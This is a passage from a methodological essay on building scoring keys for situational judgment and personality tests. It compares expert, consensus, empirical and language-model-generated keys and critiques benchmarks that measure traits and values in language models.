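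They argue that a survey can work because everyone has had a different, partial set of experiences. People therefore make different mistakes, and averaging leaves what they have in common. On this view, experts' ratings have much the same average as those of moderately experienced people but vary less around it. If the truth is the only reason two people agree, the correlation between their judgments is $r_{AB} = r_{AT} \times r_{BT}$, where $r_{AT}$ and $r_{BT}$ are the correlations of each person's judgments with the truth. Two people who each correlate .7 with the truth should then correlate .49 with each other. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only under that condition, because a shared prejudice also raises $r_{AB}$.

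Legree and colleagues collected four tests for which both experts and other people had provided ratings. One is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), whose tasks include identifying emotions in faces. The other three concern supervision or leadership.

| Test | Experts | Others | Correlation between keys | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A small panel | 193 examinees | .72 | .88 |
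| Army non-commissioned officers | 88 | 1,891 examinees | .89 | .95 |
| MSCEIT | 21 | 2,112 examinees | .91 | .98 |
| Military leadership | 50 lieutenant colonels | 355 cadets | .96 | Above .995 |

The supervision test came first, and the researchers had expected the keys to correlate between .40 and .60. The correlation was .72, or .95 after correction for the unreliability of both sets of ratings. They preferred the examinees' key because an average over 193 people was more stable than one over a few experts. They also used consensus scoring where there was no expert key. Soldiers rated how much a driver should slow down in situations such as driving in snow or after a family argument. Those whose answers were closer to the group's average had slightly fewer crashes, with correlations of up to −.20.

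In the leadership test, cadets with no experience as army leaders gave average ratings that almost matched those of lieutenant colonels with about 18 years of service. The cadets still scored lower on the test. Even their top quarter averaged .73, against .82 for the colonels. The bottom quarter of cadets produced a worse key. Their average ratings correlated .85 with the colonels' but clustered near the middle of the scale, rising only about 0.3 points for each one-point rise in the colonels' averages. A careless or ignorant crowd can thus put options in nearly the right order but understate the differences between them. If the test maker then applies a fixed cutoff, such as 4 or more for "high", few options will reach it.

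Legree and colleagues do not expect consensus scoring to work for academic subjects that respondents have not yet studied, or where opinion has split into camps. Their evidence concerns judgments of effectiveness and emotion, so it supports a judgment-based trait key only by analogy, since people also learn to recognize traits from everyday experience. It does not support scoring a trait by how many people would behave in a certain way.

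### When a respondent sees more than the majority

Suppose 70% of people see annoyance in a photographed face, while the 10% who read faces best correctly see contempt. Proportion scoring gives the majority 0.70 points and the best readers 0.10. Mode scoring gives the best readers 0. Both rules give an unusually perceptive answer the same score as an equally rare mistake. The high correlations in the table do not rule out this problem, because they are calculated across all examinees and the few best readers hardly affect them.

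The MSCEIT's developers changed its scoring twice, partly in response to this objection. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) reports that they first held that general agreement could define the correct answer because emotional expressions and language had evolved. Critics replied that this could miss people who were especially good at understanding emotions. The developers then recommended scoring each answer by the proportion of experts who chose it, so an answer chosen by 81% of the experts earned 0.81 points. A perceptive test-taker no longer had to agree with the public but still lost points for agreeing with a minority of the experts. Other researchers found that the test measured people of lower ability fairly precisely but those of higher ability much less so.

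For the 2025 revision, Mayer and colleagues used what they call veridical scoring. They wrote items based on published research on emotion and recruited eight psychologists with doctorates and publications in the field. The psychologists received a manual of 12 to 22 pages on the research behind each of the test's four parts, and they marked every response option as worth full, partial or no credit. They then discussed their disagreements and removed items without a clear answer, which left 153 of the original 159. The key still depends on human judgment, but the judges have to reconcile it with evidence that outsiders can check. Because the judges talked to each other, their final agreement doesn't show that each would have reached the same answer alone.

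The MSCEIT tests an ability, so its developers could look for correct answers in research. On a trait test, unusual respondents differ from other people in how much of the trait they have, rather than in insight. An exceptionally honest person may do something that hardly anyone else would, and an honesty scale is meant to measure that difference. The objection is therefore even more damaging to a trait key based on what most people choose than it was to the first MSCEIT.

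### How a crowd can match experts when its members do not

Brown, Grossenbacher and colleagues (2021), in *Can you crowdsource expertise?*, compared crowd and expert keys for three SJTs, on medicine, communication and the military. The crowd came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The two keys correlated between .88 and .94, but individual crowd members agreed with the experts much less well. Agreement, measured as classification consistency, was 85% for the communication test, 80% for the military test and 61% for the medical test.

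Both results can be true because the key uses the average rating, not any single rater's. If each rater had a 61% chance of correctly classifying an option as high or low, and their mistakes were independent, a majority of 35 raters would be right about 91% of the time. In Brown and colleagues' data, the average rating did better than nearly all individual raters, and 30 to 40 raters were enough to approximate the experts on most items.

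A correlation between keys, like an ICC for a whole test, can hide disagreements about individual options. The crowd was most accurate on the best and worst options, so these disagreements may not matter much for a trait key that keeps only options that are clearly high or low on the trait.

More raters do not help with an option that misleads most people. If each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This problem is most likely when a judgment needs special knowledge. Of the three tests, the medical one was the most job-specific, and individuals agreed least with the experts on it. In the study of cross-cultural competence described earlier, led by Martin-Raugh and Kochert, the experts' key predicted outcomes better than the novices' key did. Similar keys can still differ on the options that matter for prediction.

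### One test scored both ways

*Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality* scored the same answers to a dependability test with both an expert key and a choice-based consensus key, so the two keys can be compared directly. The test has 18 work situations with five responses each. In one, a report is due today, but following the required procedure would make it late. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to take each action, such as working into the night and delivering the report the next morning.

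Four psychologists rated how dependable each of 89 responses was, after the researchers dropped one that served as an attention check. The ratings averaged 2.99 on a five-point scale, so dependable and undependable responses were well balanced. The intraclass correlation was .66. If that is the reliability of one judge's ratings, the average of all four has a reliability of about .89, but if it is the reliability of the average, it falls just below the usual .70 threshold.

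The researchers standardized each respondent's ratings and the experts' average ratings, then measured the distance between them. The most dependable respondents should be closest to the experts, because they are likely to do what the experts called dependable and unlikely to do the other actions. The consensus score used unstandardized proportions, so if 32% of the sample said they were very likely to take an action, that answer earned 0.32 points. The results below come from 546 adults in the United States.

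| | Expert key | Consensus key |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient alpha | .78 | .78 |
| Fit of a single-factor model (CFI) | .95 | .67 |
| Correlation with self-rated dependability | .46 | .19 |
| Correlation with a checklist of past dependable behaviour | .29 | .21 |
| Correlation with conscientiousness | .33 | .08 |
| Correlation with agreeableness | .30 | .10 |

The comparative fit index (CFI) approaches 1 when a model fits well. The model here assumed a single trait behind all 18 situations, and it fitted the consensus scores badly even though they had the same alpha as the expert scores. One possible reason is that people who habitually use the popular part of a rating scale gain points on many items, which makes the scores consistent without making them a measure of dependability. The researchers suggest that consensus scoring favours answers in the middle of the scale.

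The two sets of scores correlated about .80, but scores this highly correlated can still differ widely in validity. If two scores correlate .80 and one of them correlates .33 with conscientiousness, the other's correlation with conscientiousness can lie anywhere between −.30 and .83. If the two scores correlated .95, the range would still be .02 to .61. The high correlations that Legree and colleagues report between expert and consensus scores therefore make very different validities less likely but do not rule them out.

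This comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the experts, because the keys differed in both who supplied them and how responses were scored, and only the expert scores benefited from standardization. The researchers could have separated these effects by measuring each respondent's standardized distance from the sample's average, or by asking a crowd how dependable each action was.

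The expert scores were only moderately good. In a joint model of the test, the self-ratings and the checklist, the situations loaded an average of .21 on the dependability factor common to all three measures and .34 on a factor specific to the test. The researchers suspect that the test partly measures knowledge of how useful dependable behaviour is. They dropped consensus scoring for their second study, of 387 people who worked in sales. In that study, the expert scores correlated .57 with self-rated dependability, .44 with conscientiousness, and −.31 and −.34 with harmful behaviour towards colleagues and the employer. The self-rating scale predicted most work outcomes at least as well as the test did. The exception was the share of their income goal that people had reached, which correlated .21 with the test and .14 with the self-ratings.

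### Language models as the crowd

A test maker can now ask twenty language models to rate every option in an afternoon. The arguments for trusting a crowd all assume that its members make different mistakes, but models share much of their training data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so replacing poor raters with better ones may make a panel less varied.

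*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of .74 to .82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. Those figures probably overstate the shared bias. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so an unexpected event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

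Much smaller correlations would still matter for a key. If the errors of $k$ raters have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as precise as that of this many independent raters:

$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$

With a correlation of .50, ten models are equivalent to 1.8 independent raters, and no number of models can be equivalent to more than two. The usual agreement statistics do not detect this because they count shared mistakes as agreement. Statistical methods that estimate the true key from disagreeing raters have the same weakness if they assume independent errors. None of these studies measured errors in trait ratings, so the correct value of $\rho$ for a trait key is unknown.

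Some of the similarity comes from how researchers question the models. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Answers drawn independently from one model showed no such groups, but they appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Anyone collecting ratings from models should therefore put each option in a separate run and vary the order, the labels and any examples. These precautions will not remove mistakes that the models learned from the same text. For those, the test maker needs raters whose errors have a different source. A few dozen people rating a sample of the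 options would show whether the models' average ratings are consistently too high or too low.

Choice-based keys are even harder to interpret when the respondents are language models. A sample of people can represent the adults of a country, but there is no obvious population of models to sample. Adding three versions of the same model changes the proportions and therefore the other models' scores. If most models in the sample would flatter a user to avoid an argument, a model that politely disagrees will get a low score on a scale meant to measure honesty.

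## Empirical keys: scoring by how options relate to an outside measure

An empirical key gives an option points because the people who choose it score high on something measured separately. It doesn't require agreement about what the option expresses. If people who choose to interrupt their talk and question two whispering listeners score unusually high on a separate measure of self-consciousness, that option earns points for self-consciousness, even if every judge took it as a sign of composure.

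The method dates from about the 1920s, when the American psychologist Edward Strong made keys for a test of vocational interests by comparing the answers of people in one occupation with those of people in general. The best-known example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley published in the early 1940s. They gave hundreds of true-or-false statements to psychiatric patients with a particular diagnosis and to a comparison group, mostly visitors to the University of Minnesota's hospitals. A statement went into the scale for that diagnosis if the two groups answered it differently, so a statement could count towards depression even if it didn't mention mood.

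### From responses to weights

The test maker first chooses a criterion, which determines what the score means. For a trait key, the criterion should be the best available measure of the trait, such as a well-tested questionnaire, ratings by people who know the respondent, or records of relevant behaviour. If a company keyed the item about the laughing colleagues against supervisors' ratings of how well people give talks, carrying on would probably earn the most points. The score might be useful to the company, but it would measure presentation skill rather than the trait.

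Next, a few hundred people answer the items and provide the criterion, preferably on different days so that a passing mood does not affect both. For each option, the test maker compares the people who chose it with everyone else, using the point-biserial correlation. This is an ordinary correlation in which one of the two variables can only be 0 (did not choose the option) or 1 (chose it):

$r_{pb} = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$

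Here $M_1$ is the mean criterion score of people who chose the option, $M_0$ is the mean for everyone else, $s$ is the standard deviation of criterion scores in the whole sample, and $p$ is the share of people who chose the option. If the criterion is standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula simplifies to $r_{pb} = M_1\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

The test maker then turns these results into weights. An option's weight can simply be its correlation. A cruder key gives 1 point for a clearly positive correlation, −1 for a clearly negative one and 0 for anything in between. A third method uses $M_1$, the mean of the people who chose the option, as the weight. Finally, the test maker cross-validates the key on a new group of people.

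### One item under three keys

Suppose 200 people answer the item about the laughing colleagues and also complete a standard questionnaire on self-consciousness. The data are invented.

| Option | Share choosing it | Choosers' mean self-consciousness | Expert key | Consensus key | Empirical key (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks own clothes | .15 | +0.60 | 1 | .15 | .25 |
| B: loses the thread | .10 | +0.80 | 1 | .10 | .27 |
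| C: carries on | .50 | −0.40 | 0 | .50 | −.40 |
| D: asks what was unclear | .25 | +0.12 | 0 | .25 | .07 |

For option A, the calculation is $0.60 \times \sqrt{.15/.85} = .25$. The expert key is the one Mussel and colleagues published, and the consensus key uses proportion scoring.

The expert and empirical keys both score A and B as high and C as low. The consensus key scores the trait in reverse, as choice-based keys do when most people are low on it. In this sample, item scores correlate .39 with self-consciousness under the expert key, .44 under the empirical key and −.44 under the consensus key.

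These data don't settle how option D should be scored. The standard error of a small correlation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or .07 for 200 people, so D's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.07 to .21. You would need about 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .07. Raising D from 0 to 1 in the expert key barely changes the item's correlation with self-consciousness, from .39 to .40, but it gives an extra point to a quarter of the sample.

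The means are more informative than the correlation, which compares people who chose D with everyone else. On average, people who chose D are 0.52 standard deviations more self-conscious than those who chose C, a gap of more than three standard errors, and 0.48 less self-conscious than those who chose A. This suggests giving D half a point, which would raise the item's correlation to .45. However, the same average could come from a mixture of very composed and very rattled speakers, which is roughly what the six invented judges disagreed about. The test maker should check the spread of criterion scores among the 50 people who chose D. If most are near the middle, D marks a middling level of self-consciousness. If they form two clusters, the option needs rewording.

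The choice of weights also matters. Weighting options by their choosers' means makes B worth a third more than A, but weighting them by their correlations makes the two almost equal, because only 20 people chose B and the correlation formula gives less weight to options that few people choose. This protects the key from chance results, but it can also undervalue a response that is rare because only people at the extreme of the trait give it. Here, the difference between the two means is smaller than its standard error, so we cannot conclude from this sample that B deserves more than A.

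### Overfitting and rare options

Every weight in an empirical key is partly accidental. When the test maker scores the same 200 people who supplied the weights, the accidents count as successes. With one item the effect is slight, but it grows with the number of options. Suppose everyone answered a whole test at random. If the test has $m$ free weights (the number of items times one less than the number of options per item) and $n$ people supply the data, the scores of those people will still correlate with the criterion by roughly

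$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{n+m}}$

A scale of 22 items, each with four equally popular options, has 66 free weights. If no option is related to the outside measure, the scale's apparent correlation with that measure is still about .50 with 200 people and about .25 with 1,000. In a new sample it would be zero.

Rare options have the least stable scores. If four of the 200 people choose an option, the standard error of their mean is about half a standard deviation, and one unusual person can change the option's score from low to high. Test makers usually merge such an option with a similar one or give it no weight until more people have chosen it. On a trait test, it is often better to recruit more people at the extremes of the trait, where rare options are most likely to be informative.

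Cross-validation can save data by using each person's responses for both building and testing. In threefold cross-validation, the test maker divides the sample into thirds, builds a key on two of them and tests it on the remaining one, then repeats this until each third has served as the test. The average of the three correlations estimates how well a key made this way will predict. The final key is normally built on everyone's data, so it should be tested again on new people when the stakes are high. Any choice based on the criterion must use only the two thirds that build the key. If the test maker picks the best items using the whole sample before splitting it, the key is already overfitted to the people it will be tested on.

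Many keys lose much of their apparent accuracy when they are tested on a second sample. Findlay's 2007 Virginia Tech master's thesis, *The Development of a Hybrid Scoring Key for a Situational Judgment Test*, describes a study by Krokos and colleagues that tried six ways of setting empirical weights for an SJT. Only the correlational method kept its predictive accuracy in the second sample.

### Prediction without a recognizable trait

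Empirical keys can help ordinary personality questionnaires predict some job outcomes. Personnel psychologists rescored the answers that 854 US law enforcement officers had given as job applicants, and related them to the officers' later training grades, work sample scores and supervisors' ratings. With the usual key, which adds up agreement with the statements, scores for conscientiousness and emotional stability had an average correlation of −.01 with these outcomes. An empirical key that weighted each response option averaged .12 in cross-validation, and one that weighted whole items averaged .17. Neither empirical key helped to predict supervisors' ratings.

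The same psychologists keyed the answers of 783 undergraduates against first-year grades. For conscientiousness, the cross-validated correlation with grades rose from .20 with the usual key to .31 with regression weights. For neuroticism, it rose from near zero to .19. The gain was smaller for managers from 13 organisations. Keys built on 1,581 of them and tested on 779 others raised the correlation with job performance from .14 to .16 or .19, depending on the method.

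Part of the gain comes from using what is specific to each item. Among the undergraduates, "work hard" correlated .25 with grades and "leave a mess in my room" only .03, although both are conscientiousness items. An extraversion scale may include a statement about loving large parties, and students who reject it may get better grades because they stay in to study. A key built on grades would then reward rejecting the statement, but the score would no longer measure extraversion. In the undergraduate data, the regression key for conscientiousness had a negative coefficient alpha because it weighted some items positively and others negatively. Such a score can predict grades well, but an admissions officer cannot clearly infer from it how conscientious an applicant is.

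An obscure key has the advantage of being harder to fake, because people find it hard to aim for the high-scoring answer if it isn't the one that sounds best. The psychologists applied the undergraduate keys to 162 other students, half of whom were told to answer as if applying to a college they badly wanted to attend. Under the usual key, the scores of those told to do this differed from the honest group's by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations on each trait. Under the empirical keys, the difference was often about 0.2 or less, although conscientiousness remained easier to fake than the other traits.

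Test makers sometimes have experts inspect an empirical key and correct weights that make no sense. For the officers, two psychologists reviewed every weight and a panel of six approved the result, but this hybrid key averaged .10, no better than the uncorrected one. The review might still be worthwhile for a trait key, whose weights have to be explicable as well as predictive. If the questionnaire data gave losing the thread a negative weight for self-consciousness, the test maker should find out why before using that weight to score anyone. Findlay also suggests using empirical results to check experts' judgments, which seems the safest use for a trait key. The experts decide what each option expresses, and the test maker investigates any option whose correlation clearly has the wrong sign.

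### How far the choice of key changes the result

Bergman, Drasgow and colleagues (2006), in *Scoring situational judgment tests*, reviewed methods for scoring SJTs and made 11 keys for a single video-based test. According to Findlay, they scored 181 university supervisors with each key, and the scores' correlations with measures of leadership ranged from −.03 to .32. Only the empirical key, the expert key and one of three hybrid keys produced statistically significant correlations. Each hybrid added an empirical key to one derived from a theory of leadership, so positive points from one could cancel negative points from the other.

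With 181 people, a correlation must reach about .15 to be significant, and the plausible range around .32 runs from about .18 to .44. The study therefore cannot reliably distinguish between keys with similar correlations. Still, a researcher who had tried only one of the weaker keys might have blamed the test when, as Bergman and colleagues warn, "it may only be the scoring key that is not valid".

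*A Comparison of Scoring Strategies for Operational Situational Judgment Tests*, from the *Journal of Organizational Psychology*, compared scoring methods on tests that employers were using. It examined how closely the methods' scores agreed, how reliable they were, how much group averages differed and how candidates ranked. Different methods could produce "wildly different rank orders", so a candidate near the top under one key might miss the job under another. An employer needs a criterion to tell which ranking is better.

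HumRRO reports that empirical keys are similar in reliability and validity to keys based on judgment, and that test makers use expert keys most often. Findlay reads the research slightly more favourably, rating empirical keys as equal or better for prediction.

Findlay also describes a case in which the criterion was doubtful. In 1991 Ostroff used an SJT to evaluate a two-day course for educators. The empirical key came from 57 trainees, split into a stronger and a weaker group by their supervisors' ratings, and it held up when cross-validated on a second group of 51. Scored with this key, the test showed an effect of the course, but neither a key based on 13 experts' answers nor the supervisors' ratings showed one. The SJT may have detected an improvement that the supervisors missed, but Findlay points out that the ratings may have been a poor criterion, in which case a key built from them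 is hard to interpret. Cross-validation cannot settle this, because a flaw in the criterion will recur in the second sample.

### Value Portrait: keying responses to people's measured values

Two recent benchmarks for language models use data from people in a similar way. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) created *Value Portrait* because they were dissatisfied with value labels based on an annotator's or model's reading of a text. They gathered 104 real queries, half put to chatbots and half to other people on an advice forum or in a newspaper column, and had GPT-4o write five different responses to each. They asked 681 people to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar responses were to their own thoughts. Each of the 520 responses received about 46 ratings.

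The participants also completed a 21-item questionnaire on the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and tradition, and a ten-item questionnaire on the Big Five. For every response, Han and colleagues correlated the ratings with all 15 scores. They linked a response to a value or trait if the correlation was stronger than .3 in either direction and had a p-value below .05. Of 7,800 correlations, 836 met both criteria, including 287 for personality traits. To score a model on a value, they ask it to rate the responses linked to that value, average those ratings and subtract its average rating across all responses.

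The procedure is an empirical key with whole responses in place of response options. The small number of raters makes it vulnerable to chance. With 46 raters, a correlation of .3 has a p-value of about .04. If none of the 7,800 relationships were real, roughly 330 would still pass, so up to two in five of the links could be accidental. An observed correlation of .32 is compatible with a true one between .03 and .56. Han and colleagues say they chose the sample size to have 80% power to detect a correlation of .3, but by the standard formula that takes about 85 people. A sample of 46 would miss a true correlation of that size almost half the time. The criterion adds more noise for the Big Five because the short questionnaire has only two items per trait.

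Some of the published examples are hard to explain. One response to "What is love?" describes love as emotional connection, shared experience and dedication. People who found it similar to their own thoughts tended to value power more (.33) and benevolence less (−.31). Another response advises a lonely person to get back in touch with family and old friends, and agreement with it correlated −.43 with agreeableness. These correlations may reflect real quirks in how people react to bland advice, or they may be accidents of small samples. Repeating the ratings with a second group could show which, at a modest cost.

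Many responses correlate with several values. Agreement with a response about sharing the cooking correlated .35 with power and .32 with benevolence, which Schwartz's theory treats as conflicting values. Across the benchmark, though, most pairs fit the theory, which arranges the ten values in a circle. Two values were 1.59 steps apart on average when a response correlated with both in the same direction, and 3.54 steps apart when the correlations went in opposite directions. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the multiple correlations are meaningful. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people's scores on neighbouring values are themselves correlated. A response that correlates with benevolence by chance will probably correlate with its neighbour universalism too.

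Han and colleagues also checked labels from two older datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA. They took 20 texts from each and had 40 people respond to every text. Only one ValueNet label and two FULCRA labels matched a value that correlated above .3 with people's responses. If every label had a true correlation of .3, a test this small would miss about half of them but should still confirm nine or ten of the 20 in each dataset. Most of the labels must therefore mark weaker relationships, or none. A generator key did little better in the same project. GPT-4o wrote 80 responses to express particular values, and only nine showed the intended relationship in human ratings.

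The labels may still be accurate descriptions despite these results, because a text can clearly express tradition and still appeal to people who do not especially value it. The empirical method measures who agrees with a response, while an annotator judges what the response expresses. The two can differ for the same reason that a trait key differs from a count of choices. For a scenario item that asks what respondents would do, the link with measured traits is usually more relevant than the annotator's label.

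### ActTraitBench: keeping only tasks that work in people

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) use human data to select tasks in *ActTraitBench*. They designed short decision tasks, each aimed at one of the 15 facets of the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire, and kept a task only if people's behaviour on it agreed with their questionnaire scores.

In the tasks, respondents give a number instead of choosing between options. In one, the respondent is buying a plain but good cup for 99 points and can add an "artistic upgrade" that doesn't make the cup work any better. The respondent says how many extra points, from 0 to 99, the upgrade is worth, then explains the decision in about 50 words. This task is meant to measure aesthetic sensitivity, a facet of openness. A number can record finer differences than four options, and nobody has to label any option high or low.

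The scoring still needs a key, and Yang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4, for this. The model was given the task, the number and the explanation, along with a definition of the facet, sample questionnaire items and criteria for each level, and it assigned a trait score from 1 to 5. To check the model's scoring, four people scored 200 responses using the same criteria. The model matched their median score exactly in 64% of cases and came within one level in 98.5%. This is good evidence that the model applies the criteria as people would, but it doesn't show whether the criteria capture the trait.

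In each of three selection rounds, people completed the tasks and the BFI-2, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the judge's scores and the questionnaire scores for the same facet. If the correlation was not significant, the team discussed what had gone wrong, rewrote the task and collected new data. They kept eleven tasks, nine with data from 94 people and two with data from 47. The correlations for these tasks ranged from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness. Four facets were left without a task, including energy level, which Yang and colleagues suspect is hard to capture in a text-only decision.

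Repeated rounds give a weak task several chances to pass. With 94 people, a task whose true correlation is only .10 has about a 16% chance of reaching significance in one round, and a 40% chance of doing so in at least one of three rounds. If it passes, its observed correlation will be at least .20, twice the true value. The trust task only just passed, and its true correlation could lie between .01 and .39. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may have inflated the correlations and recommend testing the final tasks on new participants.

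They also checked whether the tasks measure the intended traits rather than others. Combined task scores for each Big Five trait correlated between .38 and .56 with self-reports of the same trait, the highest correlations in the table. Most correlations with other traits were low. Some were higher, but self-reported traits also correlate with each other. On the questionnaire alone, extraversion correlated −.44 with neuroticism and .39 with conscientiousness, so even a perfect test of extraversion would correlate with both. This evidence is the most persuasive part of the benchmark's validation, and expert keys for multiple-choice tests rarely have it.

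### When the criterion is a self-report

Both benchmarks rely on self-report questionnaires. So do most empirical trait keys, because self-reports are cheap and cover any trait. But one reason to use scenarios is that self-reports can be flattering or mistaken, and a key built to match them will reproduce some of those errors. For example, people who like to seem calm may deny being self-conscious and also claim that they would carry on with the talk. That option will then correlate with the questionnaire regardless of what they do in front of an audience.

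The problem is worse for ActTraitBench, since the judge sees both the explanation and items from the questionnaire. Someone who writes that beautiful objects matter to them will get a high score for aesthetic sensitivity, and will probably agree with a similar statement on the BFI-2, so the correlation partly compares two self-descriptions. Correlating the number of points alone with the questionnaire would show how much of the correlation comes from the decision.

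The calibration of the scores is also circular. Yang and colleagues convert the judge's scores to the human questionnaire scale by matching percentiles, so that a score in the middle of the judge's range becomes one in the middle of the human range. They report that people's average behaviour differs from their average self-report by at most 0.18 on a five-point scale, while several models show gaps of more than 1.5. The conversion accounts for at least part of the close match in people, and the same people's data were used to select the tasks. The method therefore creates some of the contrast between people and models.

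A test maker can reduce these problems by testing the key against a different criterion that was not used to build it. After keying the laughing colleagues item against a questionnaire, for example, they could test it against ratings from the respondents' coworkers or recordings of real talks. A correlation with these would be smaller but harder to explain away.

### Whether a human key works for a language model

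An empirical key from human data assumes that whatever connects an option to a trait in people also connects them in a model. A self-conscious speaker notices the whispering, feels watched and checks for something wrong with their clothes, and the same sensitivity affects their questionnaire answers. A chatbot may choose to ask what was unclear because its developers trained it to ask clarifying questions. If that option correlated .25 with self-consciousness in people, the human key would raise the chatbot's self-consciousness score because of this training.

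Yang and colleagues say plainly that this transfer is an assumption. Their published scores for 14 models allow a rough test of it. If the human relationship held, models that describe themselves as more conscientious or more neurotic should also behave that way in the tasks. These are the correlations across the 14 models, calculated from the average scores in the paper:

| Trait | Correlation between self-report and task score |
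|---|---|
| Extraversion | −.17 |
| Agreeableness | −.10 |
| Conscientiousness | .45 |
| Neuroticism | −.42 |
| Openness | .07 |

All five correlations were between .38 and .56 among people, but only the one for conscientiousness is in that range for the models. With just fourteen models, several of them closely related, most of these figures are compatible with a wide range of true values. The result for neuroticism is still hard to reconcile with the human one, since its plausible range is −.77 to .15 if the models count as independent.

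The failure could mean that the tasks do not measure neuroticism in a model, or that they do and the self-reports are inaccurate because developers train models to describe themselves as calm. The model GLM-5 rated its own neuroticism at 1.08 out of 5, close to the minimum, but scored 3.39 on the tasks. The disagreement alone cannot show which measure is wrong. A third measure would help, such as how a model behaves over a long task that keeps failing. Another check is to instruct a model to act high or low on a trait, though this tests whether the scores respond to an instruction, not whether they describe the model's usual behaviour.

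Agreement between the two measures can also mislead. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a smaller gap between self-report and behaviour than people did, but only because most of its scores on both were near the middle of the scale. When Yang and colleagues gave seven models the questionnaire and the tasks in the same conversation, the average gap fell by more than half. The models could read their earlier answers and act accordingly, or guess what the tasks were about. Researchers should therefore collect a model's criterion data in a separate conversation.

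The same doubt applies to *Value Portrait*, whose scores for 44 models put benevolence, security and self-direction near the top. The models' ratings were consistent, with alphas from .76 to .96 for the ten values, but this consistency does not show that the models favour benevolent responses for the reasons that benevolent people do.

The direct solution is to build the key from models, using a record of their behaviour as the criterion. For an honesty scale, that might be how often each model admits a mistake in real work. However, it is hard to find enough respondents. Even 44 independent models would give every option's correlation a standard error of .15, twice that of the 200 people in the worked example, and models from one family are far from independent. Running one model 200 times measures that model more precisely but adds no new respondents. With samples this small, a test maker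 can check whether an expert key as a whole predicts the models' behaviour, but cannot estimate a separate weight for every option.

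## Keys assigned by the language model that wrote the items

A test maker can ask a language model to write two responses that a self-conscious person would choose and two that a composed person would choose. The request also serves as a scoring key, with the first two options earning 1 point and the others 0. No judge has rated the options and no respondent has chosen among them, so this generator key is correct only if the options match the request.

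With little effort, this method can produce tests larger than any panel could write. An early example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022). Lee and colleagues later compared 8,000 of its personality questions with their own test. Each question gives a statement and asks whether the respondent would say it. For example, answering "yes" to a statement that unorthodox ideas can have value counts towards openness. Each question needs only one correct label, whereas a scenario item with four options needs four, and every option must also suit the situation.

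### How a request became TRAIT's key

The TRAIT benchmark covers the Big Five and three "dark" traits: Machiavellianism (roughly, manipulativeness), narcissism and psychopathy. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 expand 71 statements from two short questionnaires for people into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, 200 for each trait. For each description, they drew 20 events at random from ATOMIC10×, a database of 6.45 million everyday situations and their likely consequences. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant events and wrote a situation and a question around each, producing 8,000 items.

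Another prompt then asked GPT-4 to answer the question with four short recommendations, two that someone high on the trait might follow and two that someone low on it might follow. The prompt named the trait but did not define it. The test's template has two slots for high responses and two for low ones, and these slots serve as the scoring key. The process overview that Lee and colleagues published includes checks on whether a question leans towards a high or low answer and whether it gives the trait away, but neither check covers the labels on the options.

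One extraversion item began as the questionnaire statement "I'm outgoing and sociable". GPT-4 turned this into a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones, and then into a situation. Someone who walks to clear their mind tells the respondent that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. The question is what this person should do.

- A: start walking alone
- B: keep the walks social
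- C: take up a new hobby that is quiet and solitary
- D: invite a new friend to a mindfulness class

Lee and colleagues print the item in shortened form and without its key, but B and D are evidently the high options. However, the person says the walks are for peace, so even a very sociable adviser might recommend A. The prompt asked GPT-4 for things that an extravert would plausibly do, whereas two of TRAIT's three sets of instructions ask the model taking the test which suggestion it would give. The key applies to both tasks only if models advise people to do what they would do themselves. A chatbot trained to be helpful may well fit its advice to the person asking instead.

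Because of the fixed quota, GPT-4 had to supply two low options for every situation, even if the situation hardly allowed any. In one agreeableness item, a member of a support group feels anxious and asks the respondent to hold their hands. In two options, the respondent does so warmly. In the other two, the respondent offers to listen and suggests breathing techniques, or recommends holding a stress ball. These options are low in agreeableness only compared with the first two, and most people would call an offer to listen kind. A respondent who chooses it scores 0, the same as one who decides in another item that a friend's comfort at the theatre "isn't your responsibility".

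A quota can also turn a writing error into a scoring error. If the template requires two high and two low options but the model writes one high and three low, the key will score one of the low options as high, and everyone who chooses it will gain a point. A judge rating the options afresh would notice the error.

GPT-4 also tends to write high and low options in different tones. In the extraversion items that Lee and colleagues print, high options are full of exclamation marks and words such as "fantastic" and "definitely", while low ones often begin with "Consider" or "Perhaps". Low options for conscientiousness tend to begin with "Just" or "Maybe just". A model trained to write in measured language may choose the low extraversion options regardless of the behavior they describe. That could account for part of GPT-4's own extraversion score, which averaged 35 out of 100. A test maker could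 check this by rewriting all four options in the same tone and seeing whether the score changes.

### The audit of 200 items

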